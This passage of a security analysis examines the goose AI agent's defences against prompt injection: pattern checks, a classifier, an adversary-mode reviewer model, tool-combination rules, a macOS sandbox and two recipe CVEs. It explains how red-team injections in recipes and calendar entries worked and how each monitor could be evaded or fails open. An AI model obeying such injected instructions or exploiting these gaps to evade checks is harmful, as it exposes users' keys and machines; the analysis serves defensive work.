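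In the August proposal, this check ran after the permission check and could change a tool call's status from "approved" to "needs approval". A flagged command should therefore pause even in autonomous mode.

This approach suits the attack on Block's developer well. Downloading and starting a program from a remote server is close to one of the listed patterns, and because goose checks the resulting command, it doesn't matter where the instructions were hidden. But because goose's code is public, an attacker can test commands against the patterns in advance and look for one that doesn't match. The documentation warns that the patterns can't catch every threat, especially new ones.

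#### A finding scored 0.75

Goose pauses and asks the user when a finding's score is above the threshold, so a lower threshold means more alerts. For example, if a shell command produces a finding with a score of 0.75, goose alerts the user at a threshold of 0.7 but runs the command without an alert at 0.8.

For months the documentation described the effect of the alert threshold backwards. One page explained that Goose shows the user findings that score above the threshold, but it also advised that lower thresholds mean fewer alerts and recommended 0.90 to 1.00 for "high-security environments". A user who chose 0.97 on that advice would have missed even the page's own sample alert, which scored 95 per cent for a command that deletes files recursively. The project corrected the documentation with version 1.59.0, on 10 November 2026, according to Releasebot. Anyone who set a high threshold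 before then should check it.

A documentation change in January also raised the default threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 (goose, 2026). The August 2025 proposal had used 0.5 in its sample settings. The finding in the example would have triggered an alert at 0.7 but not at 0.8.

#### The optional classifier

On 8 January 2026, the project merged a second detection method, proposed the previous November in *Add ML-based prompt injection detection* (dorien-koelemeijer, 2025). It uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories (here "injection" and "safe") and gives a score for its choice. Goose then uses the higher of the classifier's score and the pattern-matching score. If the patterns give a command 0.4 and the classifier gives it 0.85, the final score is 0.85, which is enough for an alert at the default threshold.

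According to the documentation, the classifier will catch more attacks and reduce false alarms. It could plausibly catch more attacks, but it seems unlikely to reduce false alarms because Goose always uses the higher score. A low score from the classifier can't cancel a high one from the patterns.

The classifier examines the tool call and the user's recent messages. As the proposal describes it, the classifier doesn't examine a recipe's instructions in the system prompt or the text of a calendar entry, the two places where Block's team put its injections. It could still flag the command that an injection produced.

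Users must provide the web address of a classification service, and goose sends the tool calls and recent messages there. A company that wants to keep that data in-house may need to run its own service. Since version 1.53.0, goose has treated an unavailable classifier as "no signal" and relied only on the patterns in that case.

### Approval requests and adversary mode

An alert only helps if the user reads it. In *Adversary Agent*, Neale, one of goose's maintainers, argues that constant approval requests can make people less safe, because they get tired of reading them and approve anyway. Users may also lack the context to judge a request. Neale gives no measurements, but the point about context fits the third campaign, because a developer reproducing a stranger's bug doesn't know in advance which commands the recipe ought to run. Block still counts user confirmation among its layers of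 defence.

Neale's alternative is adversary mode, in which a second model reviews tool calls. Before goose runs a shell command, it sends the reviewer the user's original task, the recent messages and the command. The reviewer applies rules written in plain language and returns ALLOW or BLOCK. If it returns BLOCK, goose denies the call without prompting the user, and the main agent can't retry it.

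Unlike pattern matching, the reviewer can take context into account. For example, the command-line tool `curl` can fetch a software library the user asked for or send the user's SSH keys to a stranger. Under the suggested rules, the reviewer should also block commands that download and run untrusted scripts, so it would have had a good chance of stopping Block's red team.

The reviewer might not have stopped the attack. A recipe can supply a session's opening prompt, so the attacker may have written part of the "original task" that the reviewer uses as its standard. According to goose's *Adversary Mode*, the reviewer also runs on the same model as the main agent, so text that misleads one could mislead the other.

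By default, the reviewer checks only shell commands and automation scripts. A malicious request to send an email through an extension would pass unless the user had added that tool to the list of tools to review. If the reviewer fails for any reason, goose lets the call through. People can therefore keep working during a model provider's outage, but the agent runs without this protection.

### Restricting combinations of tools

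In *Agent Guardrails and Controls* (January 2026), security engineers Carpene and Rosenzweig propose leaving the decision entirely to fixed rules in goose's code instead of to the model. They borrowed the idea from web browsers, which restrict how one website can use a person's login on another.

Under the proposal, goose would keep a list of the tools it had called since the user's last message. The first call would normally go ahead, because the model is probably responding to the user. Once a tool has returned text, the next call might be a response to that text, so goose would check whether the combination of tools is authorised. If not, it would ask the user or stop. When the user writes again, goose would clear the list and remove old tool results from the context window, so that instructions in them couldn't affect the next turn.

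In the first campaign, the model would have read the calendar and then requested a shell command, and goose would have stopped there. The rule might not have stopped the successful attack, because that attack's instructions were already in the system prompt. The shell command could have been the first tool call, which the rule treats as a response to the user.

Carpene and Rosenzweig also acknowledge that a malicious tool result could cause the model to repeat an instruction in its own reply, and that reply would stay in the context window even after goose removed the tool result. Ordinary work often combines tools, so someone would also have to decide which combinations to allow.

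The engineers said in their post that they were working on a trial version and would publish the results. The goose documentation's list of security features doesn't include it.

### The macOS sandbox

A sandbox limits what a program can do even after an attacker has taken control of it. Goose gained one for macOS in version 1.25.0, released on 23 February 2026. According to goose's setup guide, the sandbox is off unless the user sets `GOOSE_SANDBOX` to `true`, although the announcement (goose, 2026) reads as if the desktop app always runs inside it. If the user turns it on and macOS's sandbox tool is missing, goose does not start.

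The sandbox stops goose, and the programs it starts, from changing SSH keys, the files that configure the user's terminal, and goose's own settings. It also routes network traffic through a proxy, a local program that blocks connections to numerical internet addresses and to any domain on a blocklist.

These default rules would give only limited protection against an infostealer. They prevent a program from writing to the SSH folder, but the guide lists no rule against reading it, and an infostealer only needs to read the files. A blocklist also can't include a domain that an attacker has just registered. An organisation can replace the blocklist with a list of permitted domains, which is much stricter but requires an outside service, LaunchDarkly. Carpene and Rosenzweig point out that even then, a sandbox doesn't control what an agent does through its other tools, such as submitting malicious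 code to a shared project.

### Which protections are on by default?

The table sets each protection against the attack that infected the developer's laptop.

| Protection | Step it could have stopped | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar policy | None, as the attack used no invitation | At Block only |
| New Recipe Warning | The developer runs the recipe | Yes, in goose Desktop |
| Invisible-character check | Hidden instructions reach the model | Yes, for recipes |
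| Injection detection | Goose runs the download command | No |
| Adversary mode | Goose runs the download command | No |
| Tool restrictions | Probably none | Not in the documented features |
| macOS sandbox | The malware contacts a server, if the proxy blocks the address | No |

Goose also checks for known malware when a user installs an extension that runs locally. The release notes for versions 1.55.0 to 1.61.1, the last dated 26 November 2026, list no change to these defaults.

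With the default settings in autonomous mode, therefore, only the model's own resistance can stop a malicious instruction that gets past the recipe checks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models, in which between 0.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5) and 8.5 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of attack attempts succeeded. The rate for a real attack on Goose may be lower, because newer models have since replaced most of those tested and the participants knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would. It could also be higher, because the participants placed their instructions in outside data such as emails and files, whereas a recipe puts them in the system prompt, which has more influence on the model.

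### Commands that bypass the model

Two flaws reported in 2026 let an attacker run commands through goose without having to influence a model. The first was in `goose review`, a command for checking code changes. A malicious code repository could include settings that made Git, the version-control program, run the attacker's command. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the command ran before goose contacted a model and outside goose's permission system. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.44.0 and removed `goose review` in version 1.60.0.

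The other flaw involves recipe commands that goose itself runs, which start extensions on the user's machine or use the shell to check whether a task succeeded. OSV's *CVE-2026-85623* (2026), published on 4 September, reports that goose ran both kinds without a security inspection because its recipe scan didn't cover the parts of the file that contain them. VulnCheck's *goose 1.37.0 Arbitrary Command Execution via Recipe Extensions* rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10.

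This gap weakens most of the protections in the table. The New Recipe Warning shows the title, description and instructions, so a user could read the whole dialog and never see the command. Injection detection and adversary mode examine the model's tool calls, and these commands aren't tool calls. The sandbox should still restrict them, because macOS applies the sandbox's rules to every program goose starts inside it.

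The developers had known that recipes needed more attention. An August 2025 proposal by dorien-koelemeijer listed them among the routes future work should cover. Its draft code included a function for scanning recipes, but the contributor agreed to delete it when a reviewer pointed out that nothing seemed to use it.

It is unclear whether the developers have fixed the flaw. OSV and VulnCheck both list versions up to 1.49.0 as affected, but OSV lists no fixed version. Version 1.49.0 may have been the newest release when the report came out, so the cutoff doesn't show that 1.50.0 was safe. The project was publishing about one version a week in October, when it reached 1.53.0. At that rate, 1.49.0 would have come out in early September, around the same time as the report.

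CVE-2026-85623 doesn't appear in the release notes from version 1.53.0 onwards. Version 1.53.0 did fix a vulnerability, but the notes list it only as GHSA-6mg9-3cvh-9939 and don't connect it to recipes. Version 1.61.1 closed a related route through imported sessions, which are saved conversations that users load into goose. It discards any tool approvals saved in them, along with a recipe's success checks, but the notes list no such change for recipes that users open directly. Until the developers confirm a fix, anyone who receives a recipe from a stranger should read the whole file before running it, including the extensions and success checks that the warning leaves out.
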